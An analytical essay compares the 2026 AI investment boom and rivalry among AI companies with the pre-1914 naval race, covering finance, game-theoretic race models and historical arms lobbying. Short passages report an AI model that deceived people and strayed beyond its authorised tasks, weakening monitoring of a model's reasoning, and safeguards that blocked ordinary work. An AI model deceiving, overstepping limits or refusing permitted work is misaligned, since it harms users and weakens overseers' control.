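Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion in 2025 on capital expenditure (long-lived assets such as data centres and chips). For 2026, Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total of up to about $740 billion would be as much as 80 per cent more than in 2025. British spending on new warships never grew by more than about a third in a year between 1906 and 1914. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez,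 2026) includes a fifth company and gives a total of up to $828 billion.

The companies have also signed contracts that run far beyond 2026. Bloomberg counted about $1.3 trillion in future leases and $1.9 trillion in other purchases in the filings of the same four companies and Oracle, according to 凤凰网's *3万亿美元AI豪赌* (2026). Alphabet alone had promised more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta had promised more than $800 billion. Slightly less than half of Meta's total was for leases on data centres it had not yet begun to use, with payments spread over as long as 30 years.

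Until recently these companies could pay for nearly everything out of their profits. Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, meaning their capital expenditure exceeds the cash their businesses bring in. Oracle expects negative free cash flow until 2028. Alphabet raised its spending forecast in April to between $180 billion and $190 billion, and has raised it again since. In June it sold $10 billion of new shares to Berkshire Hathaway, the Miami Herald reported.

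Most of the outside money is debt. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's finding that, with chip makers and data-centre operators included, the sector is borrowing more than the British government.

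"Opaque" refers partly to debts that do not appear in a company's own accounts. A separate company borrows the money to build a data centre, and the technology company signs a long lease or guarantees the loan, so it still has to pay if the project fails. Including these promises, the Bank puts the cloud companies' total debts and commitments at over $4 trillion. "Circular" describes money that returns to the company that spent it. For example, Nvidia and Google were among seven partners that agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in November, and Anthropic needs the kind of chips and computing power both companies sell.

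### Comparing the two with national income

Capital expenditure on AI is most like the money that navies spent on new warships. The naval estimates also covered pay, fuel and repairs. Skold's debt figures imply a national income in 1914 of about £2.39 billion for Britain (£661 million divided by 0.277) and £2.20 billion for Germany. Dividing spending by income gives these shares:

| Spending | Amount | National income | Share |
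|---|---|---|---|
| New British warships, 1913–14 | £16.1 million | £2.39 billion | 0.7% |
| New German warships, 1913–14 | £11.0 million | £2.20 billion | 0.5% |
| All British naval estimates, 1914 | £51.6 million | £2.39 billion | 2.2% |
| Four American companies, 2025 | $410 billion | about $30.6 trillion | 1.3% |
| The same four, plans for 2026 | $740 billion | about $32 trillion | 2.3% |

Four companies plan to spend about three times as large a share of American national income on equipment as Britain spent of its own on new warships at the end of the race. Their planned share is about equal to what Britain spent on the whole Royal Navy.

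The comparison overstates AI spending in some ways. The companies build data centres and earn money all over the world, so American income is not quite the right thing to divide by. The $740 billion is about 0.6 per cent of world income. Some of it is also not for AI. Amazon's capital expenditure includes warehouses, for example, and Bloomberg's count of future commitments includes headsets at Meta and payments for content at Google and Amazon. But the table leaves out Oracle, the Chinese companies and everything that AI developers spend on staff.

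A share of national income also doesn't show how heavy a burden the spending is for whoever pays. The British central government spent only about 7 per cent of national income before the war, and the navy took roughly a quarter of that, so an extra few million pounds for ships could split a Cabinet. Alphabet plans to spend the equivalent of about half its 2025 revenue in 2026, and the company can do so without asking the public for anything.

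### Why investors want speed

Outside shareholders can't order the leading developers to build faster, because founders hold most of the votes at several of them. These shareholders influence the pace through the price they will pay for shares.

Anthropic is the clearest example because it sells little besides AI. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. In November investors valued it at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times those annual sales. If sales stopped growing and Anthropic kept a quarter of them as profit, it would earn $17 billion a year. That is a return of about 1.1 per cent on $1.5 trillion, much less than a government bond pays. The price makes sense only if revenue grows several times over. Anthropic has projected revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, according to a Reuters report published in The Straits Times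 as *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). At the same profit margin, that would still return only a little over 3 per cent.

To grow that fast, a developer needs a model that customers prefer to the alternatives, and some customers switch quickly. Within about two weeks of its release, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra accounted for 13 per cent of the business spending on AI that the expenses company Ramp tracks, compared with 8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable. On the marketplace OpenRouter, users spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years. Large companies take longer to change supplier, and some investors told Reuters that this was why Astra did not worry them.

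Long-term contracts for computing power add to the pressure. Randall (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*, reports that Anthropic agreed to $517 billion of these contracts in the 11 months to August 2026, about eight years' revenue at its July rate. A developer signs such a contract because it expects to grow, and then it must grow to pay for it. If its models fall behind, it loses customers but still owes the same amount.

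A commercial AI developer has to keep returning to investors. When Anthropic raised money in May at a valuation of $965 billion, its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the funding would help the company "stay at the research frontier", according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (2026). The money pays for better models, which bring in revenue, which supports a higher valuation and lets the company raise its next round more cheaply. A year of slow progress would disrupt several of these steps at once.

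### Why investors also want restraint

The same investors worry about the cost. In July Alphabet announced that its cloud revenue had grown by 82 per cent, but investors focused more on its AI spending, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants' $724 Billion AI Bill Sparks Investor Worry* (2026). In late October, fears about spending helped take $1 trillion off the value of the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange.

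Higher interest rates make investors less patient. At 8 per cent interest, a profit of $100 that arrives in ten years is worth about $46 today. At 10 per cent it is worth about $39, or 17 per cent less. A profit that arrives in two years loses less than 4 per cent of its value from the same change. So when rates rise, a company that promises large profits in the 2030s loses much more of its value than one that is already making them. Rates rose in 2026. The Bank of England attributes the rise mainly to energy prices, but adds that the AI boom may be pushing up the cost of borrowing worldwide, including for the AI companies themselves.

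Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, warned on 9 November that AI investment could threaten financial stability if profits came late or the public lost trust in the technology, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). Lenders who take this warning seriously will charge higher interest or demand more collateral.

An investor who wants profits sooner gives a developer a reason to postpone its next expensive training run, but also a reason to release whatever it has already trained. The developer has already spent most of what a finished model costs, and the model earns nothing until customers can use it. Demands for profit could therefore slow research and speed up releases, which would be bad if the extra months would otherwise have gone to safety testing. A treasury had no comparable effect on its navy, because a battleship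 earned no money however early it was ready.

### Anthropic's autumn

Anthropic faced both pressures in autumn 2026. In June it had sent American regulators a confidential draft of its filing to sell shares to the public. The sale depended on market conditions, according to the company's notice (Anthropic, 2026). By September the company was considering raising as much as $100 billion at a valuation of around $2 trillion, according to Randall, and investors expected the shares to start trading as early as October.

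On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay arguing that the whole industry should improve its models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, both supported him. On Monday AI-related shares fell around the world.

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, did not expect investors to hold the essay against Anthropic. He told CNBC that they would mind if the companies gave up going public, buying computing power or training new models, but that nobody was saying they would.

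Six days after the essay, Reuters reported, citing three unnamed sources, that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model before its share offering to counter OpenAI's momentum. Astra's success had led some potential investors to question whether Anthropic was still the leading supplier to businesses. One source said Anthropic was assessing the new model's safety as part of the decision. People familiar with the company's thinking described discussions about how to balance new models against profits now that interest rates were rising. Anthropic declined to comment.

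The Reuters report fits the chain from valuation to growth to new models very well, but it does not prove that the share offering overrode the chief executive's principles. Anthropic was only considering a release, and it would have wanted an answer to Astra even without a share offering. Amodei had also asked for an industry-wide slowdown, but a company can want that and still refuse to fall behind alone, just as the British Liberals wanted a naval agreement with Germany while they built eight dreadnoughts. Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, on sale by mid-November, but Reuters did not name the model under discussion.

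The share offering slipped by several weeks. On 18 November Anthropic set the price at $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 range it had given investors, and increased the number of shares from 825 million to 980 million. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, and Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, both give the valuation as $1.5 trillion. Multiplying the price by the number of shares gives proceeds of $81.3 billion, the figure in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Oreskovic gives $79.4 billion. Either figure makes it the largest share offering in history, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. The sale of $26 billion of non-voting shares to the seven partners brought the total to about $107 billion.

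Will Hobbs, investment chief at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy that the valuation was "too rich for our tastes". It was a quarter below September's $2 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading and were back to about $95 by the afternoon.

On 30 November, 11 days after the shares began trading, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The next day the share price passed $110, up from about $82 a week earlier. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, attributes the rise to the shares' entry into a major index and to news that Anthropic's models might have broken some encryption standards, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. It does suggest that they will tolerate a short delay. It is much less clear whether they would accept a long one while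 OpenAI and Google kept going.

OpenAI's Altman, by contrast, ruled out a share offering in 2026. In an interview that *Fortune* published on the same Saturday as Amodei's essay, he said that concerns about AI safety made it an "ill-advised" time to go public. This removed one deadline, but OpenAI still depends on investors because it needs private money on a huge scale. It raised $122 billion in the funding round it announced in March.

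Altman may also have had financial reasons to wait. Pejic calculates that OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was 24 times Anthropic's, on revenue of $10 billion to Anthropic's $17 billion. Pejic thinks public investors would now value OpenAI at less than the $1.25 trillion it most recently sought from private investors, and that a low price would damage confidence in the company. But Pejic wrote this after Anthropic's listing, and in September OpenAI had the most talked-about model on the market, so Altman's stated reason could be the real one.

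### What would stop each race

The House of Commons could have ended the British building programme by rejecting the naval estimates, which would probably also have brought down the government, but it never came close. The Reichstag could not easily cancel ships that the Navy Laws had already promised, but it could refuse the taxes to pay for more, and doing so slowed Germany from four large ships a year to two. No fiscal crisis forced either country to stop, and both were still building when war broke out.

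The equivalent for AI would be a loss of market confidence. If investors came to expect much less revenue from AI, share prices would fall, companies could no longer raise much by selling shares, and lenders would demand higher interest. Companies would first cancel orders for unstarted data centres but still owe money under their existing contracts. The Bank of England thinks these commitments could come under strain in this case.

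A moderate fall in the stock market would not be enough to stop investors from funding AI developers. In the week Anthropic's shares began trading, companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in market value, according to Morningstar, but Anthropic still sold more shares than planned, and at a higher price.

A deeper and longer fall would hurt some developers more than others. OpenAI has large losses and no older business to support it. Anthropic is closer to covering its current costs from sales, but it would need rapid growth to pay for hundreds of billions of dollars of future computing power. Alphabet is in a much better position. Its free cash flow is negative because it invests more than its business brings in, but that business still brings in well over $100 billion a year in cash. If lenders disappeared, Alphabet could cut its spending to that level and keep training models.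 Pejic already expects Anthropic and Google to pull ahead of the rest because they have the best access to capital. Chinese developers also need investors, but some could turn to state funds.

The equipment would also remain usable if its owners went bankrupt. Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in the telecoms crash of 2000–2002, and other companies took over their fibre-optic cables and kept using them. AI chips go out of date much faster than cables, so a five-year crash would waste a lot of them. A short crash would let the surviving developers buy computing power cheaply.

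A market collapse would therefore probably reduce the number of developers and delay the largest training runs, perhaps by years, without stopping development. It would be a poor substitute for a decision to slow down, because investors would cut off the companies with the weakest finances, which may not be the ones taking the greatest risks.

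## How does rivalry between companies drive the pace?

Armstrong and Vickers competed for the Admiralty's orders, but the Cabinet had already fixed the number of battleships, so Britain got the same number whichever company won. A company that lost an order had no reason to build a better battleship at its own expense, because the Admiralty, the only British customer, had already bought what it wanted.

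OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have millions of customers who can compare their products and switch, so each company sets its pace partly in response to the other two. They would keep competing even if they had no foreign rivals. A state navy has no comparable rival at home, because taxpayers can't choose to fund a different one.

### Two races at once

Niall Ferguson argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) that two barely controlled AI races are under way, one among a handful of companies and one between the United States and China. He compares them to the late 1950s, when mafia families fought over the narcotics trade while the Americans and Soviets built nuclear weapons. He claims that less competition between the superpowers would "reduce the need for mafia-like behavior" by the American companies.

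The description is sound, but the claim about calming the companies is doubtful. A treaty with Beijing would not stop ChatGPT and Claude from competing for customers such as banks. It might help indirectly, by making Washington more willing to regulate, which could slow the companies. In May 2026 President Trump postponed an order on reviewing new models, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. If the fear of losing that lead faded, such rules might face less resistance.

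Ferguson's own history also counts against him. Arms control steadied the nuclear race in the 1970s and 1980s, but the mafia wars went on until the mid-1980s, when prosecutors broke up the Commission, the families' governing council, in a series of trials. Détente had no part in this. Ferguson also proposes separate remedies: an arms control agreement between the two governments, and a binding agreement among the companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

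Competition between AI companies probably drives the race between the superpowers more than the reverse. A model that a company builds to beat a rival in San Francisco can also alarm the Chinese government. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos, which could find security flaws that people had missed for decades. Ferguson thinks this mattered more to China than to Anthropic's competitors, because China would have nothing comparable for at least six months.

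### Why more racers can mean less care

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams receives a random capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

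A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and all choose the same safety level *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, so its expected payoff rises by ε*se*/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case lowering its safety makes a disaster more likely by ε, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*). If that exceeds 1, the teams choose full safety.

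With µ = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety level of one-half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams choose one-fifth, which raises the chance to 80 per cent. When there are more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. If enmity falls to one-half, the chance of disaster drops to zero for two teams and to 60 per cent for five.

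The formulas for teams that know more give these chances of disaster, all at *e* = 1:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, µ = 1 | 5 teams, µ = 1 | 2 teams, µ = 2 | 5 teams, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

When µ is higher, skill matters more and skimping on safety helps less, so the risk falls. The risk rises when teams know their own strength and their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak takes more chances, and a leader that sees a rival close behind skimps on safety to stay ahead.

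In the model, the race has a finish and one team takes the prize. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that AI may instead be a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead but never reach a finish. They would still have a reason to hurry, especially when the gap between them is small. But a company can also benefit from coming second, because it can use the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for the rules to become clear. If being first is worth little, a company has little reason to skimp on safety to get there.

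Companies are probably less hostile to each other than enemy governments are. A company whose model comes second keeps many of its customers, and Google, which owns shares in Anthropic, makes money when Anthropic does well. On the other hand, there are more companies than superpowers.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan estimates the length and shared danger of a race between AI companies. The race runs from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Two companies take 28 months, with a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe. Three take 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance, and four or five take under 15 months, with an 81 per cent chance. With three companies, if a common rule limited research to the level best for them jointly, the race would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe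 would be 6 per cent.

In Gan's analysis, each of the three companies accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes at least 8.3 percentage points of hazard (the risk of catastrophe, added up month by month). Impatience for the profits accounts for 0.25 points, which triples to 0.75 because each company bears only a third of the danger it adds. The chance of beating the others accounts for the remaining 7.5.

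Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of competition until a race between three companies produced the same figures, so they are not forecasts. If the starting risk is 25 per cent instead, competition for the prize explains less of the danger. If each new company brings its own danger instead of sharing a fixed total, companies may research more slowly as the field grows, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

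Rivals may also hold back out of self-interest. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that lose all future profits if a disaster happens, which becomes possible once the better firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. Suppose profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both firms race, and safety research advances at half their top speed. Keeping level with safety research lowers profit growth by five points, so both firms are better off doing so if racing carries a disaster risk above about 5 per cent a year. Even then, each may be tempted to race. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms always race when the risk is low, may do either when it is moderate, and hold back when it is high, so a firm that underestimates the risk will race when it should not.

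### What rivals know about each other

Better information about German shipbuilding would have calmed the British naval scare of 1909, but in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing more about rivals' progress can make a race more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that whether such information reduces or increases the danger depends on how much a small lead is worth.

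They model two states and let luck play a part. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, the first state wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)],

where *m* measures how decisive the race is. A state that leads by 0.1 wins 52 per cent of the time when *m* is 1, 65 per cent when it is 6, and 88 per cent when it is 20. States that learn they are far apart compete less, and states that learn they are close cut corners. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, open information makes the race safer than secrecy when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above.

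Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviets had four. Sputnik is the opposite case. Its launch in October 1957 publicly revealed a small Soviet lead, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. These cases don't test the theory, because the researchers picked them to fit its different situations.

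AI companies can test each other's models as soon as they are released, and the best models are close in capability. This combination would be dangerous if a small lead decided the race. So far, a small lead has not been decisive. The top place changed hands several times in autumn 2026, and no company dropped out. A small lead could become decisive if AI systems took over AI research.

Companies know little about each other's unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh find that this makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a large lead before its rival notices. Gan finds that if every company published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that suited them jointly. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also helps foreign competitors.

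A company that is behind may be more dangerous than the leader. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe conclude that a state far behind tends to give up, but a hostile state fairly close behind may gamble on an unsafe technology. They compare the hostile state to a runner who can win only by cutting a corner.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran a similar race with people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. The 338 participants played in pairs, and in each round they chose between a safe step and an unsafe one that took them 1.5 times as far and paid more. Unsafe steps raised a player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no difference.

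Players reacted more to each other. In the fullest statistical models, the odds of an unsafe choice were more than 80 per cent higher after the opponent had made one. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker, because the link between being ahead and playing safe was significant in one of those models but not in another. The researchers also looked for both patterns only after their main predictions had failed. And players risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI company can put other people at risk.

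### Two launches in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) noted that each cost $10 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) that a customer sends and $50 per million that the model writes.

Training takes months, so OpenAI cannot have built Astra in response to Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The Rundown AI's *Fable 5.1 restarts frontier competition with fewer interruptions and new cost tradeoffs* reports that OpenAI had already promised Astra would arrive "soon". If either company moved its release date, it was more likely Anthropic, because Astra's coming release was public knowledge. On the day Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, Latent Space's *Claude Fable/Mythos 5.1* (2026) described a "familiar window to take the narrative" before Astra arrived, with models from xAI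 and Google also on the way. That was the newsletter's interpretation, and Anthropic did not explain its timing.

Some launches will also fall close together by chance. Suppose each of four companies releases an important model every eight weeks, at random. The chance that a particular launch falls within two days of one by a given rival is 5 in 56, or about 9 per cent. For any of the three rivals, it is about 24 per cent. Over a year, each company would probably have at least one launch that close to a rival's, even if no company was reacting to another.

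The price is better evidence that OpenAI was reacting. Fable 5, the previous version, had cost the same, so OpenAI knew what price it had to match. In *GPT-6 Astra*, Willison (2026) called the new model "clearly OpenAI's Fable competitor". OpenAI's launch page, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, compares the two models on more than a dozen tests. OpenAI may have added these scores later, as eWeek reported that neither company had compared its model directly with the other's at launch.

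The most direct evidence is the Reuters report that Anthropic considered releasing another model to counter Astra's success, though its coming share offering gave it a second reason. Google was releasing models even faster. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, counted four Google releases in seven weeks (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026). The count includes both large and small steps. Gemini 4 Carbon scored nine points above its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's index, whereas Neon's appeal was that it did coding work at about half the cost of Anthropic's best models.

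This suggests that rivals affect launch dates and prices within weeks. Their effect on research is slower and harder to see, because companies order their chips far ahead.

Customers quickly reward a successful launch, as the jump in Astra's share of business spending showed. Companies also compete for staff. Ferguson puts the number of elite AI engineers and data scientists in the hundreds. He notes that the American government's centre for AI standards has a budget of $10 million, less than one senior researcher can earn at a leading company. In 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

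Researchers who change jobs bring their knowledge of what works, which keeps the leading companies close together. Many also want to work on the best models, so a company that slows down may lose them. But staff can also press for caution. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition for an international way to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. They wrote that no company could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". OpenAI had just paused some of its training for two weeks and still had the most talked-about model in September, so a company can evidently pause briefly without falling behind.

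### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model deceived people more and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

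OpenAI gave up a new product in the middle of a close race, and neither report mentions a government order. This is good evidence that competition does not always override caution. But it was a fairly easy time to be careful. Askell and colleagues expect companies to be more willing to hold back when they would lose little if their rivals did not. OpenAI already had a popular model on sale, and it had a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market by mid-November. A model that deceives its users is also a bad product, so we can't tell from this decision whether OpenAI would shelve one that pleased its customers and endangered everyone else.

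OpenAI's restraint did not visibly slow its competitors. Google released its four models in roughly the same weeks, and Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's index on 28 October. Similarly, in Gan's model, if one of three companies cuts its research almost to nothing, the others reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three.

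### Can rivalry raise safety standards?

A company that sells a dangerous product can lose customers, pay damages or bring regulation on itself. Askell and colleagues think these pressures apply to AI but are weaker than in most industries, partly because customers can't easily judge how safe a model is. Customers also have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. A car with faulty brakes, for example, endangers pedestrians as well as the driver who chose it.

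Courts can cover some of that gap. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI points to the protections it has built for young users. No navy faced such a check before 1914, and in Britain nobody could sue the Crown for negligence until 1947. The Royal Navy discovered its unsafe practices in battle, when three of its battlecruisers blew up at Jutland in 1916, killing more than 3,000 men. Historians largely blame crews who had stacked propellant in the open and left safety doors unlatched to fire faster.

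AI companies advertise safety. OpenAI introduced Astra as the world's "most intelligent and aligned model". On OpenAI's own test of unsafe behaviour during computer use, Astra scored 2.4 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 9.5 per cent (lower is better). A customer whose files the model might delete has good reason to care about this. The decline in OpenAI's ability to monitor Astra's written reasoning matters a great deal for controlling future models, but it probably loses the company few sales.

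Customers can also punish caution. *Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 Capabilities* describes Fable 5 as clearly the best model of its time, yet reports that it never made up more than about 11 per cent of what businesses tracked by Ramp spent on Anthropic. Two common complaints were that its safeguards blocked ordinary work and that Anthropic required records to be kept for 30 days. Anthropic eased both in Fable 5.1. The commercial pressure was towards fewer restrictions, though some of the easing was surely an improvement, since blocking harmless work protects nobody. Even the new version reportedly treated a military metaphor in a mathematics discussion as a hacking request.

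Anthropic's Dario Amodei has long argued for a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a good safety practice and its rivals copy it to avoid looking careless. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied its safeguards to tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024. The order fits Amodei's argument, but governments also pressed for such policies. Britain had asked the companies for safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks at the next summit, in Seoul.

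Ferguson is more cynical. Anthropic gave more than 50 organisations early access to Mythos so that they could repair their software, and he saw this as a show of strength to its competitors disguised as a precaution. It could easily have been both, and the repairs were useful either way.

Companies can also copy each other's lower standards. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such adjustment and to check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Even so, the clause makes OpenAI's standards depend partly on what its least careful competitor does.

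Better safety methods can encourage companies to go faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if the companies kept to the same speed. Because they speed up, the chance falls only to 66 per cent.

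## Do the firms that profit from a race help to create it?

Arms firms earned more when governments were afraid of each other, so critics have long suspected them of spreading the fear. They most often cite the British naval scare of 1909. For three years before the scare, H. H. Mulliner, managing director of the Coventry Ordnance Works, had been warning the government about German gun-making while much of his own factory stood idle.

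### Mulliner's warnings

Mulliner first wrote in May 1906, and a general at the War Office passed the letter to the Admiralty. He reported that Krupp was extending its works at Essen and installing machinery that could only be for heavy guns and their mountings. According to a newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, he thought Krupp's output could go "far in excess of the whole capacity" of Britain. Krupp's capacity mattered because a dreadnought's gun mountings took longer to make than its hull. Mulliner's own firm, Coventry, also made mountings and wanted orders for them.

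In *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, the historian Matthew Seligmann went through the Admiralty's files and found that it had already learned of Krupp's extensions in 1905. British naval attachés had toured Essen and seen the building work. Captain Henry Jackson, who was responsible for the navy's shipbuilding, noted on Mulliner's letter that he wanted confirmation from "an unprejudiced source". When Mulliner wrote again in July 1908, the director of naval intelligence remarked that the attaché had already reported the same thing.

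In October 1908 a Berlin newspaper reported that the German navy had already ordered two battleships of the 1909 programme, about six months early. The new attaché confirmed it, and the news alarmed the Admiralty. British planners had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts by spring 1912. They now feared 17, or even 21, against 18 of their own. In January 1909 the Sea Lords signed a statement affirming that Germany was building faster, and made it known that they would resign if ministers ignored them.

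The Admiralty sought a second opinion from Vickers, an arms firm that stood to gain at least as much as Coventry from a larger programme. Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who helped run Vickers, went to Germany in February. When Schichau refused to let him into its Danzig yard, he walked out onto the ice in front of the yard and saw the keel of a battleship that was not due to be started until April. He also reported that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel for the second half of 1909, about as much as all the main British arms firms used in a year. Seligmann presumes that officials trusted Dawson because of his naval background.

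Mulliner did eventually reach ministers, and he later claimed that his interviews with them in February 1909 had persuaded the government (Gisborne Times, 1909). On 3 March he met the prime minister, Asquith, at 10 Downing Street. Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare* argues that this meeting changed policy, because the government published its higher naval estimates ten days later. But the Cabinet had reached its compromise on the number of ships on 24 February, a week before the meeting.

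He may have had more influence through the Opposition. According to Hansard, the First Lord, Reginald McKenna, told the Commons that the Opposition's leader had relied on a contractor the Admiralty had never employed in the row over gun mountings. The contractor was very likely Coventry. The government committed to the second four ships in July.

Mulliner was right about Krupp's factory but wrong about how it would affect German shipbuilding. A letter in The Spectator's *Lord Cawdor and Mr. Mulliner's Charges* (1909) pointed out that a country with more capacity does not necessarily finish its ships sooner. German yards still took 36 to 40 months to build a large ship, partly because the navy kept changing designs and Krupp delivered armour late. In spring 1912 Germany had ten dreadnoughts.

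Arming All Sides calls Mulliner's claims entirely false, and several historians have treated the whole scare as based on suspicion. Seligmann's account is more convincing because it draws on what officials wrote to each other in private. The early orders were real, as Tirpitz admitted in the Reichstag, but the Admiralty wrongly assumed that ships begun early would also enter service early. This seems to have been an honest mistake, since an internal Admiralty handbook still listed the early orders as fact in 1913, long after anyone needed them to win a budget.

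As early as August 1908, the outgoing attaché, Philip Dumas, had given Fisher the innocent explanation that German yards needed to keep their men employed. A German shipyard's need for work probably did more to cause the scare than a British gunmaker's, and the shipyard's managers weren't trying to frighten anyone.

Mulliner lost his job over the affair. Papers Past's *Imperial Defence* calls him the "late director" in early August 1909, when he attacked the Admiralty in a letter to *The Times*. He said it had refused Coventry contracts until his fellow directors asked him to resign. The dates are consistent with his claim. The company still had no order for heavy mountings in mid-July, according to Hansard (1909), and received a conditional one on 20 August, according to McKenna's later answer in Hansard (1909). But the government had just decided to build four more battleships, which needed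 mountings whoever ran the company. Arming All Sides says Mulliner left with a handsome payoff. Coventry lost money on the orders it received.

### Navy leagues and Kehr's thesis

Suppliers could also pay other people to call for ships. Krupp and other industrialists helped set up and fund the German Navy League in 1898. Its first secretary, Victor Schweinburg, edited a newspaper that Krupp supported, and the connection caused such a scandal that he soon had to resign. By 1914 the league had more than 300,000 direct members, or about a million including affiliated clubs. Britain's slightly older Navy League had roughly 100,000.

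Krupp could pay for pamphlets, but it would have struggled to attract that many members to the Navy League with money. Tirpitz's press office also supplied much of the publicity. From about 1905 some of the league's leaders embarrassed him by demanding more ships than he wanted. The historian Geoff Eley sees the league as a genuine nationalist movement that neither its funders nor the government fully controlled.

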